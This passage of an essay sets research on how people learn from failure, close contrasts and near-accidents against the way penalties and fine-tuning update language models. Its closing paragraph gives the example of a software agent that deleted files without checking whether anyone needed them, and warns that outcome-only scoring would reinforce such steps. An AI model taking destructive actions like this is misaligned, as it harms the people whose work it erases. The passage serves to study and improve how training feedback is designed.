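This criticism does not account for all the evidence for tuning out. Participants in the 2019 study also remembered fewer of their own choices after failure, which consistency alone would not explain. *Learning from failure*, a 2024 paper with six experiments and 1,306 participants, found the disadvantage again in several versions of the task. It also found that when the task followed a rule and the researchers briefly explained that rule after the feedback, people learned at least as well after failure, and sometimes better.

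### Learning from close contrasts

Mary Gick and Katherine Paterson extended Winston's idea of the near-miss from toy blocks to human learners in *Do Contrasting Examples Facilitate Schema Acquisition and Analogical Transfer?* (1992). They used a well-known puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumor with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions.

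People rarely find this solution, even after reading a story about an army that splits up and converges on a fortress. Gick and Paterson gave some participants similar stories that lacked a crucial feature of the solution. Participants who studied these near-misses described the general principle better and were more likely to apply it to the tumor without a hint. They seem to have learned from the contrast which part of the story mattered. The result concerns one principle and one family of puzzles, so it is weak evidence about how many contrasts a learner would need for a more complicated rule.

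In *The Effectiveness of Using Incorrect Examples to Support Learning about Decimal Magnitude* (2012), Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson had 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils compare worked examples about the size of decimals. Some compared a correct example with an incorrect one, and others compared two correct examples. A typical mistake is to think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. Pupils who saw the incorrect examples learned the procedures better, remembered more of the correct concepts and had fewer misconceptions. They also discussed the correct concepts more often while they worked.

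Prior knowledge made no measurable difference in that study, but it did in a 2007 study by Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl, who taught probability to university students. Incorrect examples helped students who already knew something about the subject. Weaker students did better without them unless the researchers pointed out where the error was, which suggests that a near-miss helps only if the learner can find the difference that matters.

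Children learning to talk are a more natural case. A child says "he goed" and a parent replies "he went". In *The Contrast Theory of Negative Input* (1997), Matthew Saxton proposed that hearing such a reply immediately after the error shows the child that the correct form should replace the error. He taught 36 children, about five years old, six invented verbs with irregular past tenses. The children heard some of the past tenses as replies to their own errors and others in ordinary speech. They used the correct form more often, and made fewer errors, with the verbs they had been corrected on.

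The experiment measured only immediate effects. Gary Marcus had argued in 1993 that parents' responses to errors are too inconsistent for a child to rely on. Children also learn grammar in homes where adults seldom correct them. In 2005, Saxton and two colleagues recorded 12 young children at home and again 12 weeks later. Corrective replies were associated with later improvement for only 3 of 13 kinds of grammatical error. So contrasts can teach children grammar, but they probably don't account for most of the grammar children learn.

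### Near-accidents that look like successes

In safety research, a "near-miss" is usually an event that almost became an accident. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge such events. Participants read about a manager who took risks in preparing an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third had a serious problem that the spacecraft survived only by luck.

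Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In further studies, people who knew about earlier near-misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. They seemed to treat each near-miss as evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

People don't always draw this conclusion. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that the details of an escape can make people more careful if they lead people to see it as a disaster that nearly happened. If a hurricane spares a house, the owner may feel safe, but a tree that falls just beside the house is a reminder of what could have happened.

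### What carries over to a gradient step

A gradient update depends on the loss, the probabilities and the network's parameters, so a model can't ignore a penalty because failure is unpleasant or threatens its self-image. If people learn less after failure partly because they tune out, that part of their disadvantage is no reason to avoid penalties in training, and neither is the benefit of describing payments as losses.

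Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022) argue in *You Think Failure is Hard?* that failure is hard to learn from both because of emotion and because it conveys its information less directly than success. The second obstacle does apply to language models, and its size depends on how many other answers are possible. With only two possible answers, if the wrong one has probability p, the right one has probability 1 − p, so unlikelihood training, which minimizes −log(1 − p), is identical to SFT on the right answer. With many possible answers, the two losses differ.

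This matches the main pattern in the human experiments, where the feedback "incorrect" didn't help with Luganda translations and helped most on questions with two options. But it doesn't explain why students still gained 16 points from seeing the answer to a two-option question. That advantage seems to come from human memory or attention, so it isn't evidence for correcting a model.

People's tendency to correct confident errors most readily probably doesn't carry over to language models either. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 90%, the right one 5% and a third answer 5%. One SFT step of size 1 raises the right answer to 24%, but the wrong one still has 67%. If the model had started with 40% on the wrong answer and 30% on each of the others, the same step would raise the right answer to 55% and lower the wrong one to 24%. A confident error produces a larger update,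 as a surprise does in people, but the model also starts further from the right answer. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a review of research on testing and feedback, also links the human effect to theories in which learning depends on prediction error. But the example shows that prediction error alone needn't make confident mistakes the easiest to correct.

Guessing before seeing the answer has no clear equivalent in ordinary SFT, where every correction already starts from the model's own prediction. Recovery training is closer, but it aims to teach the model to get out of a bad start, while the human experiments test whether a wrong guess makes the right answer easier to remember.

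Estes's rats are a poor guide to how long a penalty's effect on a model lasts. The rats still wanted food, and they could find out that the shocks had stopped. A trained model's parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again, so the effect can't wear off just because time has passed. Further training can still undo it, but experiments on rats can't show how later updates affect shared parameters. The finding about alternatives is more relevant, since a penalty on a model also works better when a good answer is already likely.

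People also seem to check feedback against what they already know. Metcalfe and Eich (2019), in *Memory and truth*, sometimes gave people false feedback on general knowledge questions. When people had first answered correctly, they gave the right answer on the final test 87% of the time after false feedback and 95% after true feedback. When they had first answered wrongly, they gave the right answer 42% of the time after true feedback and 3% after false feedback. SFT has no such check, which is how false medical advice could change Epifano's models. Trainers therefore can't count on a model to reject a bad correction.

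The evidence on close contrasts applies in part to language models. A near-miss holds the same information for any learner able to use it, and Hamdan and Yuret's results with plausible wrong answers suggest that models can, as do the experiments with matched harmful and harmless requests. But people can ask why two examples differ, and the pupils who compared right and wrong decimals discussed this. A gradient step involves no such reasoning, although a trainer can include an explanation in the text the model imitates. Training on close pairs can also make a model's preferred answer less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement. This risk has no obvious parallel in Saxton's experiment, since rejecting "goed" doesn't seem to make a child less likely to say "went".

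All these comparisons are also limited because most of the human experiments taught facts with one right answer, such as the meaning of a Luganda word. The novelist's request has many acceptable answers, and the hard part is telling them apart from harmful ones. Vocabulary research can support the value of a definite target, but it can't show which of many good answers the target should be.

Near-misses offer the most direct warning, because the mistake comes from what the feedback measures and requires no motive or emotion. A trainer who scores only final outcomes will reward a mathematical solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out, or a software agent that deleted files without checking whether anyone needed them, if no one did. The update makes the careless steps more likely along with the good ones, just as Dillon and Tinsley's participants gave the lucky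 manager credit for a risky decision. To avoid this, the trainer has to judge the steps as well as the result.
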